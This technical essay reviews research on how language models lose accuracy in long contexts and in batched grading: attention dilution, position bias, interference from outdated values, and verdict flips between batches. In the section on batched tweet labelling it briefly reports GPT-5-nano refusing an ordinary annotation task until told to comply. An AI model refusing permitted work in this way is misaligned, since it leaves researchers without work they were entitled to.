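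Position had no notable effect in Chroma's basic task, unlike in *Lost in the Middle*. This may be because Chroma tested newer models, but the texts also differed. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, every passage without the answer was still relevant to the question, whereas Chroma tested position in mostly irrelevant text. Proposals in a queue resemble each other, so Chroma's result is weak evidence that a proposal's place in the queue no longer matters.

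When distractors were present, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. A score that counts only correct answers doesn't distinguish between these errors, but in a review, failing to find an answer would let faulty proposals through, while confident wrong answers would produce false alarms.

Two other experiments are closer to ordinary use. In one, models answered 306 questions about a long chat history. Every model did better when given about 300 tokens of relevant extracts than when given the full history of about 113,000 tokens. Extra reasoning raised scores on both versions but did not close the gap. In the other, models had to copy a list that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it. Accuracy fell as the list grew, and models placed the different word correctly most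 often when it came early in the list. In this task the output grows with the input, as it does when a reviewer writes a verdict on every proposal.

All 18 models found the needle more often when the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order than when they left the essays intact. This doesn't fit an explanation based on tiredness, because a person would probably find the shuffled text more exhausting. Chroma offers no firm explanation. The company makes search software that picks out relevant text for models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts work badly, but it has published its code so others can repeat the tests.

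### How much models lose in 2026

The largest recent comparison, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), covers 35 models that anyone can download. Software generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. Roig tested 26 of the models at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss at the longer length was 10.4 points, and losses ranged from 3.2 points for GLM 4.7 to 28.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. The one exception was Llama 3.2 1B, which scored poorly at both lengths, and Roig attributes its rise from 25% to 29% to noise.

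Some of that loss occurs because the questions get harder as the context grows. About half of the question types require the model to combine facts from several documents, for example by counting or adding them up, and a longer context holds more documents to combine. Questions about a single document measure the effect of length more fairly. The score of Qwen3 Coder 480B, a large model, fell from 92.9% at 32,000 tokens to 81.7% at 200,000 on single-document questions, and from 93.1% to 60.7% on questions that combined documents.

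Roig also included questions about people, things and details that appear nowhere in the documents. Qwen3 Coder invented answers to 12.2% of these at 32,000 tokens and 27.6% at 200,000. If a correct answer about a single document counts as a hit and an invented answer as a false alarm, its sensitivity (d′) fell from 2.63 to 1.50, while its response bias (criterion) stayed at about −0.15. The fit with signal detection theory is rough, because a wrong answer about a real fact also counts as a miss. Still, the model seems to have lost sensitivity, and telling it to be more cautious would not restore that.

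The decline was sometimes abrupt. GLM 4.6 scored 93.3% at 32,000 tokens, 85.8% at 128,000 and 37.7% at 200,000, where it invented answers to 72% of the questions about facts that weren't in the text. GLM 4.7 lost only 3.2 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then another 26 at 200,000. Anyone planning to put a long queue into one prompt should test the model at that length, since a good result at a shorter one may not carry over.

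Position effects also reappeared in *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which compared Jev with two ordinary language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. Jev picks from a fixed set of options instead of writing text, much as a reviewer picks "approve" or "reject". On BABILong, a test that hides simple statements in the text of books, all three models did worst when the supporting sentence was near the middle. Jev's accuracy there was 80.4%. These contexts held at most 16,000 tokens, so the dip does not require an extremely long text. BABILong often includes several similar statements about people's movements, which may be why it shows a dip and Chroma's basic task does not.

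On LongBench, a collection of questions about real documents, Jev's score fell from 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% on inputs of around 20,000. The longer documents came with different questions, so length may not explain the whole drop. But all three models' scores also fell between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens on BABILong and on a multiple-choice version of NoLiMa, where the researchers controlled the length. Choosing from fixed options makes answering simpler, but the model still has to find the evidence.

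Small models remain much weaker. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B's score on NoLiMa falls from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000. The paper's proposed remedy changes how the model represents position and raises those scores to 38.0% and 8.3%, but most of the decline remains.

The strongest models now handle far longer texts. Agentpedia, a website for developers, quotes scores for two of Anthropic's 2026 models on GraphWalks, a test in which the text is a long list of links between items with random names. In one version, the model must list every item that links directly to a named item. In the other, it starts from a named item and follows links outwards, step by step. The scores are F1 values, which combine recall with the share of the listed items that are correct:

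| Task and length | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links, 1 million tokens | 97.5 | 83.3 |
| Following links, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.9 |
| Following links, 1 million tokens | 79.4 | 68.1 |

These scores supersede older results from models that are now obsolete, including GPT-3.5-Turbo's trouble with 3,000 tokens, the needles that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 missed, and the effective lengths in RULER. Those results don't establish limits on what current models can find. However, the new scores do not show that length has stopped mattering. Mythos 5's score on following links fell 11.7 points between 256,000 and 1 million tokens, although the larger list also makes the task harder, as Chroma notes about this test. Comparing the two tasks at 1 million tokens is cleaner. Mythos 5 scores 18 points higher on the direct version, where every relevant line contains the name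 in the question.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. But a model can stay on task and still miss faults in a long record, and its notes contain only what seemed important when it wrote them.

### Searching for an unknown fault

Suppose one of the 96 proposals pays a consultancy called Harbour Partners, which belongs to the applicant's brother. "Which proposal pays Harbour Partners?" is an ordinary needle question, and a good model will answer it correctly in a text of almost any length. "Which proposal has a conflict of interest?" is closer to a NoLiMa question, because the text never uses those words and the model must connect the payment to the family tie. If the question is "Is anything wrong with these proposals?", the model must also work out what kind of fault to look for.

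Needle tests also normally contain only one needle, so the search can end once it is found. A reviewer does not know how many faults the queue holds, if any, so it must keep looking after finding one. This makes false alarms a serious problem. Checking 96 proposals against ten rules takes 960 judgements. If each judgement wrongly reports a fault 1% of the time, the queue will produce nearly ten false alarms, which would far outnumber three real faults.

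Some faults are omissions, such as a safety approval that the applicant never obtained, so no sentence in the proposal matches them. AbsenceBench tests whether models notice that a piece of text is missing, and Chroma says that performance on it also falls as the input grows.

A reviewer that must quote its evidence is easier to check, but only when it finds a fault. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), models must answer a question about a text of up to a million characters and cite the fact the answer depends on. The citation shows whether a model that answered wrongly missed the fact or found it and drew the wrong conclusion. When a reviewer rejects a proposal, a person can look up the quoted sentence in seconds. An approval has no such sentence to quote, so a person can confirm it only by reading the proposal again.

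Needle tests may exaggerate the difficulty of review in one respect, though. A model that writes a verdict on each proposal in turn can locate each one by its heading, since "proposal 41" in its own output matches a heading in the text. It then has to judge about 1,000 tokens instead of searching 96,500. NoLiMa's multiple-choice results suggest that such pointers help a great deal, so asking for a separate verdict on every proposal should work better than asking which ones are faulty. However, the other 95 proposals are still in the context, and many will contain sentences that resemble the evidence for a fault in proposal 41.

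## What changes inside the model as text accumulates

The other ninety-five proposals can affect a model's verdict on proposal 41 only by changing the numbers the model computes before reaching that verdict. Researchers can measure those numbers when a model's internals are public. In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) tracked three of them as models wrote, combined them into a score, and called the pattern they saw cognitive fatigue. A transformer is a model built from attention layers, and an autoregressive one writes one token at a time. Other researchers explain the same kind of decline without appealing to anything like tiredness.

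### The Fatigue Index

The score, called the Fatigue Index, turns each of three signals into a penalty between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average:

| Signal | Measurement | Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the prompt | Share of the last layer's attention that goes to the first 64 tokens of the prompt | One minus the share | 0.40 |
| Uncertainty about the next token | Entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and rises as more become plausible | Zero between 3.8 and 5.0, higher outside that band | 0.35 |
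| Drift | Distance between the model's representation of the latest token and of the prompt's last token | Rises to 1 at a fixed cap | 0.25 |

Suppose the prompt gets 10% of the attention, entropy is 1.9 and drift is half the cap. The index is then 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.66, which is above the 0.50 level at which an alarm turns on.

In the main tests, the small model OPT-2.7B wrote 27,405 answers to questions from three public datasets. The index correlated strongly with repetition, at 0.82 to 0.86 depending on the dataset. On one dataset, it ranked a severely repetitive answer above one without severe repetition 97.6% of the time. Entropy alone scored 95.4%, drift alone 92.9%, and low attention to the prompt 30.7%. Guessing would score 50%, so attention to the prompt tended to be higher in the most repetitive answers. Attention still has the largest weight in the index,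 on the grounds that it reflects how well a model follows instructions, which this test did not measure.

It is much less clear whether the index predicts wrong answers. According to the paper's abstract, it predicts "task degradation", but the limitations section restricts the validated claim to repetition and excludes factual errors. A wrong verdict on a proposal need not be repetitive. Part of the correlation with repetition is also automatic, because repetitive text makes the next token easy to predict, which lowers entropy. The entropy band doesn't suit verdicts either. A reviewer that gives "approve" and "reject" equal probability has an entropy of at most 1, which the index counts as abnormally confident. All nine models in one comparison had an average entropy below 3.8.

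The timing doesn't look like fatigue from a long queue. No answer was longer than 120 tokens, about the length of one verdict with a short reason, and the index rose sharply over the first five tokens and then levelled off. In a separate test, the model gave almost no attention to a 1,446-token prompt from the first step of writing, before it had written anything, and much more to a 192-token prompt.

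The nine models had between 1 and 13 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), so the results may not apply to the far larger models people would now choose as reviewers. Drift grew at similar rates in most of the nine, but the larger ones stayed coherent while drifting, which suggests that drift is not damage in itself. Marwah and colleagues call fatigue an analogy and warn against taking it literally.

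### Competition for a fixed amount of attention

Attention to the prompt can fall simply because there is more text to attend to. To turn scores into shares, the model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose one relevant token scores a points above n others, which all have the same score s. Its share is

e^(s+a) / (e^(s+a) + n·e^s) = e^a / (e^a + n)

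With a lead of 8, e^a is about 2,981. The relevant token then has nearly three times the weight of 1,000 others combined, but only a small fraction of the weight of 100,000. Rearranging the formula gives the lead needed to hold a given share:

a = ln n + ln(share / (1 − share))

| Other tokens (n) | Share with a lead of 8 | Lead needed for a 75% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 23% | 10.3 |
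| 100,000 | 3% | 12.6 |

Each tenfold increase in text therefore requires 2.3 more points of lead. In the queue of 96 proposals, a telltale token with a lead of 8 would get about 67% of the attention if its proposal had its own prompt, and 3% if all the proposals shared one.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured this dilution in BlockSearch, a small model they trained to pick out the document that answers a question. They split one attention layer's output into the part from the right document and the part from all the others. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the right document's part fell from 0.91 times the size of the whole output to 0.01 times. The whole output shrank by only about a third, so material from other documents had taken the right document's place. BlockSearch's accuracy fell from 95.8%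 to 0.2%.

BlockSearch was trained on collections of only 256 documents, which probably made the collapse worse. But Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model with no special training for this task, also fell from 95.0% to 16.2%.

### Where real models escape the formula

If the formula held exactly, a relevant token with a lead of 8 would get 0.3% of the attention among a million others. Yet Claude Mythos 5 lists direct links almost perfectly in a text of that length. Real tokens do not all score the same, and those that score far below the average get very little weight. A token 5 points below the average has 1/148 of the weight of an average token, so 100,000 of them weigh as much as about 670 average ones.

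Each layer also has many attention heads that calculate scores separately, and one head can find what the others miss. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the 16 heads in BlockSearch's layer ranked the right document first for 33% of questions, but the heads' combined scores did so for only 6%.

Developers can widen every lead by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows in a simplified model that the factor should grow as the logarithm of the text's length. A smaller factor makes the tokens' representations alike, and a larger one stops the tokens from exchanging information. The result supports the scaling already used in Qwen models. But there may be no single correct rule. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*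 (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) finds that the right factor depends on how many competitors score close to the top, and *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that different heads need different factors.

This scaling raised BlockSearch's accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. Conventional search software built on the same model reached 20.2%, so most of the remaining errors come from the difficulty of the task. Even after the correction, the right document received only 1.9% of the layer's attention. A small share can evidently be enough for a correct answer, and the formula predicts only that share, not accuracy.

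A more drastic remedy is to change the rule that turns scores into shares. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) describes a rule that gives low-scoring tokens a share of exactly zero, so adding more of them doesn't reduce the relevant token's share.

### Neutral text and similar text

If low-scoring tokens have little effect, neutral filler should do little harm. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. At a length of 32,000 tokens, a model with 1.5 billion parameters still gave the right code at least 96% of the time. When Liu replaced the filler with an equal length of sentences in the same form as the hidden one, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

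That second result exaggerates the effect of similar text. Liu drew the subjects of the filler sentences from only 51 nouns, so a long text contained many conflicting codes for the river, and even a perfect reader would have had to guess which one was right. In shorter texts that happened to contain only one code for the river, accuracy was 97% to 100%, even though the other sentences had the same form.

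Liu also compared attention with accuracy in 126,473 trials on five small models. The share of attention on the right sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the model's confidence in the right code fell, while text length explained at most 8%. In texts without a rival code, attention explained only 2% to 10%, so most of its predictive power came from the contradictory texts.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer test, in which every question had one correct answer. Models received 300 records, about 20,000 tokens in all, and only the records without the answer changed between conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly when those records were unrelated to the one with the answer, but only 88.9% when they shared its format. GPT-4.1 fell from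 100% to 96.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Giving the people in the other records the same surname as the person in the correct one did almost no harm. Proposals written on the same form most resemble the same-format condition.

Their theory replaces the n equal tokens with n competing tokens whose scores vary at random. The highest of these scores rises roughly as √(2 ln n) standard deviations, from 3.7 with 1,000 competing tokens to 4.8 with 100,000. The relevant item's score has to match this maximum. That is a weaker requirement than ln n because it ignores the combined weight of the other competing tokens. Only text similar enough to compete with the relevant item counts towards n.

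Competition for attention may not explain every loss. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) blocked all attention to the filler, leaving a gap of 30,000 positions between the two parts of each exam question. Llama 3.1 8B still lost 21 points. Liu objects that such gaps never occur in training. In the secret-code test, blocking attention to 32,000 tokens of filler cut accuracy by 46 points, but the same filler did not reduce accuracy when the model could attend to it.

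That undermines the blocked-attention experiment as evidence about length. But Liu also found that adding 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered a small model's score on exam questions from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. Competition does not easily explain the loss from blank space, which contains nothing that could be mistaken for the answer. Long runs of blank space are unusual, though, so the harm may come from unfamiliar input.

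### Why the beginning and end stand out

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which gives the first tokens an advantage that grows with every layer. If each of three tokens divides its attention equally between itself and any earlier ones, the third token is an equal mix of all three after one layer. The second layer mixes the three again, but by then the second token is half first token and the third is one-third first token, so the first token's share of the third rises to 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9, or 61%. After a third layer, it is 79%.

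Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. In a model with enough layers and no information about position, the first token comes to dominate every other token's representation, regardless of the text. Their model leaves out the direct path that lets tokens in a real transformer keep their earlier representations. This path slows the process.

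Position encoding, which represents how far apart tokens are, has the opposite effect in the versions studied. It lowers the scores of distant tokens and so gives recent text more weight. The balance between the two effects depends on the number of layers and how steeply the scores fall with distance.

In one experiment, researchers trained small attention-only networks to read eight labelled items and give the label of the one that matched a ninth. The networks were biased towards early items, even though the matching item's position was random in training. The bias grew with more layers and shrank with position encoding. Performance dipped for items in the middle only when the researchers trained networks with position encoding on sequences where the match was always first or last.

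The dip in *Lost in the Middle* may therefore result from patterns learned from training data as well as the model's design. That would help explain why the dip varies between models.

### Interference from outdated facts

Suppose an applicant revises a budget five times and the reviewer needs the latest figure. The original and the first four revisions have the same label and almost the same form as the latest one. Psychologists call this problem proactive interference, in which something learned earlier makes it harder to recall its replacement.

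Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models lists of updates to 46 labels, such as "visual art" or "landform". Each label received between 3 and 400 values in turn, and the model had to report the last value for each. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates per label, so going from 10 updates to 100 lowered accuracy about as much as going from 4 to 40. Most medium-sized models reached zero accuracy by 400 updates, while the largest stayed fairly accurate.

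At first, the models' wrong answers were mostly values that came just before the latest one. As updates accumulated, the models returned much older values and eventually some that had never appeared. Older values also interfere with people's recall, but human recall stops declining after a certain number of updates.

Because more updates also make the text longer, Wang and Sun ran a second experiment that kept the list the same length and varied only how many labels the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly 100% accurate with two labels and under 5% accurate with 46. Text length therefore can't fully explain the drop, but the experiment changed how much work the answer required as well as the amount of interference.

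Telling models to forget the earlier values improved accuracy by less than 10 points, and the errors then clustered just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange, made up of a question about the values so far, an invented answer, and a new request to track the updates that followed, worked much better. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45, even though the exchange left all the old values in the context and made it slightly longer.

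### A smaller lead among more options

Models can also have trouble choosing one item from many. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models questions with 5 to 160 numbered options and measured the probability each model assigned to each option's number as the answer. As the number of options grew, the right option's lead over the highest-scoring wrong one shrank, and sometimes the wrong one scored higher. In Llama 3.1 8B, this happened mainly because the right option's score fell, while the scores of the wrong options stayed fairly stable.

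Adding as many as 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text did not reproduce the decline. Llama's accuracy rose slightly on general-knowledge questions but fell by 3.5 to 8.5 points on medical diagnosis, so length may account for part of the loss on diagnosis.

Attention shares alone don't seem to explain why models favor early options in a long list. With 80 options, both Llama and a smaller model, Phi-4-mini, chose options near the start too often. But Llama spread its attention fairly evenly over the list, and Phi-4-mini gave more to the later options. Asking a model which of 96 proposals is the worst would risk the same bias. Asking for a separate verdict on each proposal might avoid it, because the model would not have to rank them.

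### Depletion or load

Fatigue could mean depletion, in which work uses up some capacity until rest restores it. Or a reviewer could be under load, with the same capacity as before but more to handle at once. Load disappears as soon as someone removes the extra material.

Depletion is a disputed idea even for people. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* describes resource models, in which attention draws on a limited pool that needs rest to refill. *Feeling the force* summarises the opportunity-cost model, in which tiredness signals that another activity, such as daydreaming, would be more rewarding. *The Role of Subjective Expectations for Exhaustion and Recovery* notes that the supposed resource remains mostly undefined, and that apparently depleted people can carry on if someone pays them.

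The evidence suggests that load, rather than depletion, degrades a model's performance. Attention shares add up to one for every new token, however many tokens the model has already processed, so processing text does not use up attention. Wang and Sun's experiments also suggest a limit on how much a model can handle at once, although they describe interference as exhausting resources. Llama 4 Maverick made almost no mistakes when it had to report two labels, even though the lists were as long as when it had to report 46. The fake exchange also restored accuracy by adding text, which should not replenish a depleted resource.

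Du and colleagues tested removal more directly. They asked Mistral 7B to copy out the relevant part of a long prompt, then gave it only the copy and the question in a new prompt, with no rest in between. When the original prompt contained about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised accuracy on school maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% the model scored with no filler.

The Fatigue Index comes closest to describing something that builds up through work, because drift can grow as the model writes. But drift depends on the text in the context, including the model's own earlier output, and a reset removes all of that text. The opportunity-cost model of fatigue fits no better than the depletion model, because it implies that a tired reviewer could do the task if given a good enough reason to try. The language models Wang and Sun tested gained little from instructions to concentrate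 on the latest updates.

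## Grading many items in one prompt

Putting many items in one prompt saves money because the model reads the instructions once per batch instead of once per item. Labelling 100,000 texts on four questions takes 400,000 requests at one text and one question per request, but only 4,000 at 25 texts and all four questions per request. Researchers disagree about whether batching harms the results, though their findings can both be right. Those who measured accuracy mostly found little loss in batches of up to 100, while those who followed individual items found that many verdicts changed when they shuffled the same items into different batches.

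### Batches of up to 1,000 tweets

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, had eight production models label 3,962 tweets about content moderation in batches of 1 to 1,000. Two trained assistants had already coded each tweet on at least one of four questions, including its relevance and topic. Six models lost less than 2 points of accuracy when the batch size rose from 1 to 100, while token costs fell by over 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost the least accuracy, at most 1.1 points at any batch size. The Google and Alibaba models lost 3 to 4 points in batches of 1,000.

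GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches. Many of their replies broke the required format, so software could not read the labels. GPT-5-nano also sometimes refused the task until the researchers added an instruction to comply. Part of the drop may therefore come from missing answers rather than wrong ones, and missing answers are much easier to notice.

The effect of batch size differed between questions, which the overall averages don't show. On relevance, most models lost 5 to 9 points in batches of 1,000 tweets. On topic, several models became more accurate in larger batches, possibly because seeing many tweets together helped them tell the categories apart. The researchers ran each condition only once, with the tweets in one fixed order. Only 611 tweets had a topic label, so at the largest batch size each model's topic score comes from a single reply.

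A second experiment kept the batch at 25 tweets and asked more questions about each one. Going from one question to 25 lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 6.1 points in seven models and by 15.5 in GPT-5-nano. But the instructions for 25 questions are also longer, at about 5,700 tokens compared with 2,300 for four questions. To test the effect of length, Pipal and colleagues padded a four-question prompt to 5,700 tokens with background text about content moderation. All eight models did as well with it as with the short four-question prompt, so the loss came from the extra questions rather than the extra text. The padding added only about 3,400 tokens, though, so the result is little evidence about a queue of 100,000 tokens.

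*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports a similar loss when a model judges one text against several criteria in the same reply. Accuracy fell in seven of eight settings. The smaller of two judges, Qwen2.5-3B, marked criteria as met more often, which raised both its hits and its false alarms. This pattern is consistent with a looser decision threshold in signal detection theory.

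### Where accuracy starts to fall

Some models lose accuracy on some tasks in batches much smaller than 100. In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting*, Xu, Zhao and Xie (2026) tested three Qwen3 models on batches of 1 to 64 items. Accuracy stayed nearly level below about 16 items when the models sorted news stories by topic, and below about 8 when they solved school maths problems. In larger batches it fell steeply, most of all for the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters. That model sometimes wrote repetitive or malformed text in its largest batches.

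Performance held up at larger batch sizes when the items were abstracts from medical studies. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) asked models which of 790 abstracts belonged in a review of stem cell trials. GPT-5 mini's recall fell from 88% in batches of 200 to 48% in batches of 400. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall was still 98% with all 790 in one prompt. The usable batch size evidently depends on both the model and the work each item requires, so a result for tweets is weak evidence about 1,000-token proposals.

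Newer commercial models show no drop in accuracy on simple tasks as batches grow. Qu, Madden and Li (2026), in *Low-Latency Semantic Processing with Optimal Prompt-Level Batching*, tested five of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy on tweets and film reviews did not change between single items and batches of 100. But each task had only 100 documents, which gives a standard error of 3 points at 90% accuracy, so the tests could miss a modest loss.

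Batching can also improve accuracy. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) reports that two reasoning models' average accuracy on 13 tests rose from 75.0% to 78.2% when they answered up to 15 questions at once. Their reasoning per question fell from 2,950 tokens to 710. In a human reviewer, a similar drop in time spent on each case late in the day would look like fatigue.

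### The same items in different batches

These accuracy curves don't show whether a particular item would get the same verdict in another batch. In an example from *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a science test asked how an organism's optimum condition relates to its range of tolerance, and a student correctly answered that the optimum lies within the range. The model Qwen3-4B marked the answer correct on its own and in one random batch of 25, but only partially correct in two other random batches. It gave its chosen mark a probability of at least 85% every time.

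To find out how common this is, the researchers took 2,000 items for each of three tasks: rating how harmful online comments are, grading short science answers, and predicting a review's star rating from its text. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone and then in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into batches three times. They turned each rating into a yes-or-no decision. For example, they counted a comment as flagged if the model rated it as a personal insult or worse.

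Some verdicts change for trivial reasons, so Xie and Alanwar ran baselines. They renamed the labels in front of the items, reworded the instruction, and reran the same batches one at a time to measure numerical noise. The most disruptive baseline changed 4.2% to 8.4% of decisions on harm and grading, and noise alone changed 0.5% to 2.1%. New random batches changed 11% to 22%. In four larger models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6% to 15%, which was 4.2 to 9.1 points more than the most disruptive baseline.

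These are the results on harm for four of the small models and two of the larger ones:

| Model | Changed by a new batch | Largest baseline | AUROC, alone → batched | Flagged, alone → batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 4.6% | 0.781 → 0.777 | 58% → 60% |
| Gemma-4, small version | 13.0% | 4.4% | 0.827 → 0.835 | 49% → 31% |
| Granite | 15.7% | 5.9% | 0.824 → 0.834 | 59% → 43% |
| GLM-4, small version | 16.2% | 6.5% | 0.805 → 0.772 | 48% → 48% |
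| Qwen3-32B | 14.6% | 5.5% | 0.760 → 0.815 | 64% → 50% |
| Gemma-4, 31B version | 8.4% | 2.6% | 0.837 → 0.869 | 54% → 45% |

AUROC measures ranking accuracy as the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen harmful comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Across the five small models, batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010 on harm and grading, so a check of ranking accuracy would have shown little wrong.

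The share of flagged comments moved much more. The small Gemma-4 ranked comments slightly better in batches but flagged 31% of them instead of 49%, which suggests a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity. GLM-4 flagged 48% of comments either way, but putting comments in a new batch changed 16% of its decisions. Someone who only wanted to estimate how much harmful material a website contains could use GLM-4's batched totals safely enough, but not Gemma-4's. Both models are a problem for the people who wrote the comments, because batching can change the decision on an individual comment.

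Star ratings were far more stable. A new batch changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of the decisions on whether a review gave at least four stars. The exact number of stars changed for 16% to 21% of reviews, but most of those changes, such as from one star to two, did not cross the four-star threshold. The task was easy for the models, with an AUROC of 0.96, and few reviews were borderline. On harm and grading, however, a model's confidence was only a limited guide to whether its judgment would stay the same. Among items a model had judged confidently on their own, 6% to 21% still received different judgments in different batches.

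Prompt length explains little of this. With only five items in the prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions on harm and grading already differed from the verdict on the same item judged alone. With 50 items, 12% to 23% differed. That is an increase of only a few percentage points, whereas long-context degradation should get steadily worse as the text grows.

### The probability of a flip

Xie and Alanwar call a grader separable if its verdict on an item never depends on the other items in the prompt or on the item's position. Grading each item in its own prompt guarantees separability, apart from numerical noise, but grading items in a batch does not.

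Suppose a reviewer would reject a certain proposal in a share p of all the random batches it could land in. Now put the proposal in two independent random batches. The chance of a rejection followed by an approval is p(1 − p), and the chance of an approval followed by a rejection is (1 − p)p. The two verdicts therefore differ with probability

2p(1 − p)

A proposal that the reviewer rejects in 90% of batches has p = 0.9, so it flips with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. The maximum is 50%, at p = 0.5. The expected flip rate is the average of this probability over all items. It is zero only if every p is 0 or 1, in which case the reviewer's decisions are separable.

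A flip rate of 15% could come from a few very unstable items or from many slightly unstable ones. The rate would be 15% if 30% of items were decided by coin toss and the rest never changed, or if 83% of items got the same decision 90% of the time and the rest never changed. On harm and grading, the small models gave between 24% and 50% of items at least one dissenting decision over six batches, so the instability is not confined to a few hard items.

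Reshuffling the batches changed an average of 14.8% of decisions on these two tasks in the small models and 10.1% in the larger ones. At those rates, it would change the verdict on about 14 of the 96 proposals with the small models and about 10 with the larger ones. Verdicts on clear-cut proposals would change less often, as the star ratings did.

### Why a small influence flips many verdicts

As in signal detection theory, suppose that the model scores each item and compares the score with a cut-off. An item's score in a batch is its average score plus a shift due to the batch. The shift can flip the verdict only if the item's average is close to the cut-off. If the shifts double in size, the zone in which items can flip becomes twice as wide and holds about twice as many items. Doubling the shifts also quadruples the variance that the batch adds, so the flip rate grows with the square root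 of that variance.

If the scores follow bell curves and half the items lie above the cut-off, the rule is

flip rate = arccos(1 − D) / π ≈ √(2D) / π

where D is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the batch and the angle is in radians. AUROC responds differently, because its loss grows in proportion to D itself. The table applies both rules to a model that would score 0.80 if batches had no effect, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items:

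| Share of variance from the batch | Decisions that flip | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.800 |
| 1% | 4.5% | 0.798 |
| 4% | 9.0% | 0.794 |
| 10% | 14.4% | 0.784 |

When the share of variance due to batches rises from 1% to 4%, twice as many decisions flip. At 10%, one decision in seven flips, but AUROC falls by less than 0.02. Xie and Alanwar estimate that batches accounted for 6% to 24% of the variance on harm and grading tasks, and less than 1% on star ratings.

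Accuracy can stay level for a simpler reason too. Suppose a reviewer judges the 96 proposals in two different sets of batches and makes 16 mistakes each time. If nine proposals are wrong both times, seven are wrong only the first time and seven only the second. Accuracy is 83% in both runs, yet 14 verdicts have flipped. In general,

flip rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and e₁₂ is the share of items wrong in both runs. Two runs with 90% accuracy could disagree on anything from none of the items to 20% of them.

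The flat curves are therefore not evidence of separability. Qu and colleagues suggest that modern models can judge each document in a batch independently, but they measured accuracy, which cannot establish that. Pipal and colleagues used only one shuffled order, so their results don't show how verdicts vary between random batches of the same size. But they published the models' raw output, so anyone could compare the label each tweet received alone with the one it received in a batch.

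### When the average improves and the decisions get worse

In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had two models decide from titles and abstracts which studies belonged in five literature reviews, first one study at a time and then in batches of 20. Depending on the review, batching changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

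In one review, 71 of the 2,048 candidate studies were relevant. Batching raised Llama's F2 score on it from 0.37 to 0.46. F2 combines recall with the share of included studies that are relevant, and gives recall more weight. In batches, Llama added 29 relevant and 72 irrelevant studies that it had previously excluded, and dropped 13 relevant ones that it had previously included. That means 85 decisions changed from right to wrong and only 29 from wrong to right, but the net gain of 16 relevant studies was enough to raise the F2 score. This may be a good trade for a research team that can discard irrelevant studies later, but it would be a poor one if every inclusion were expensive.

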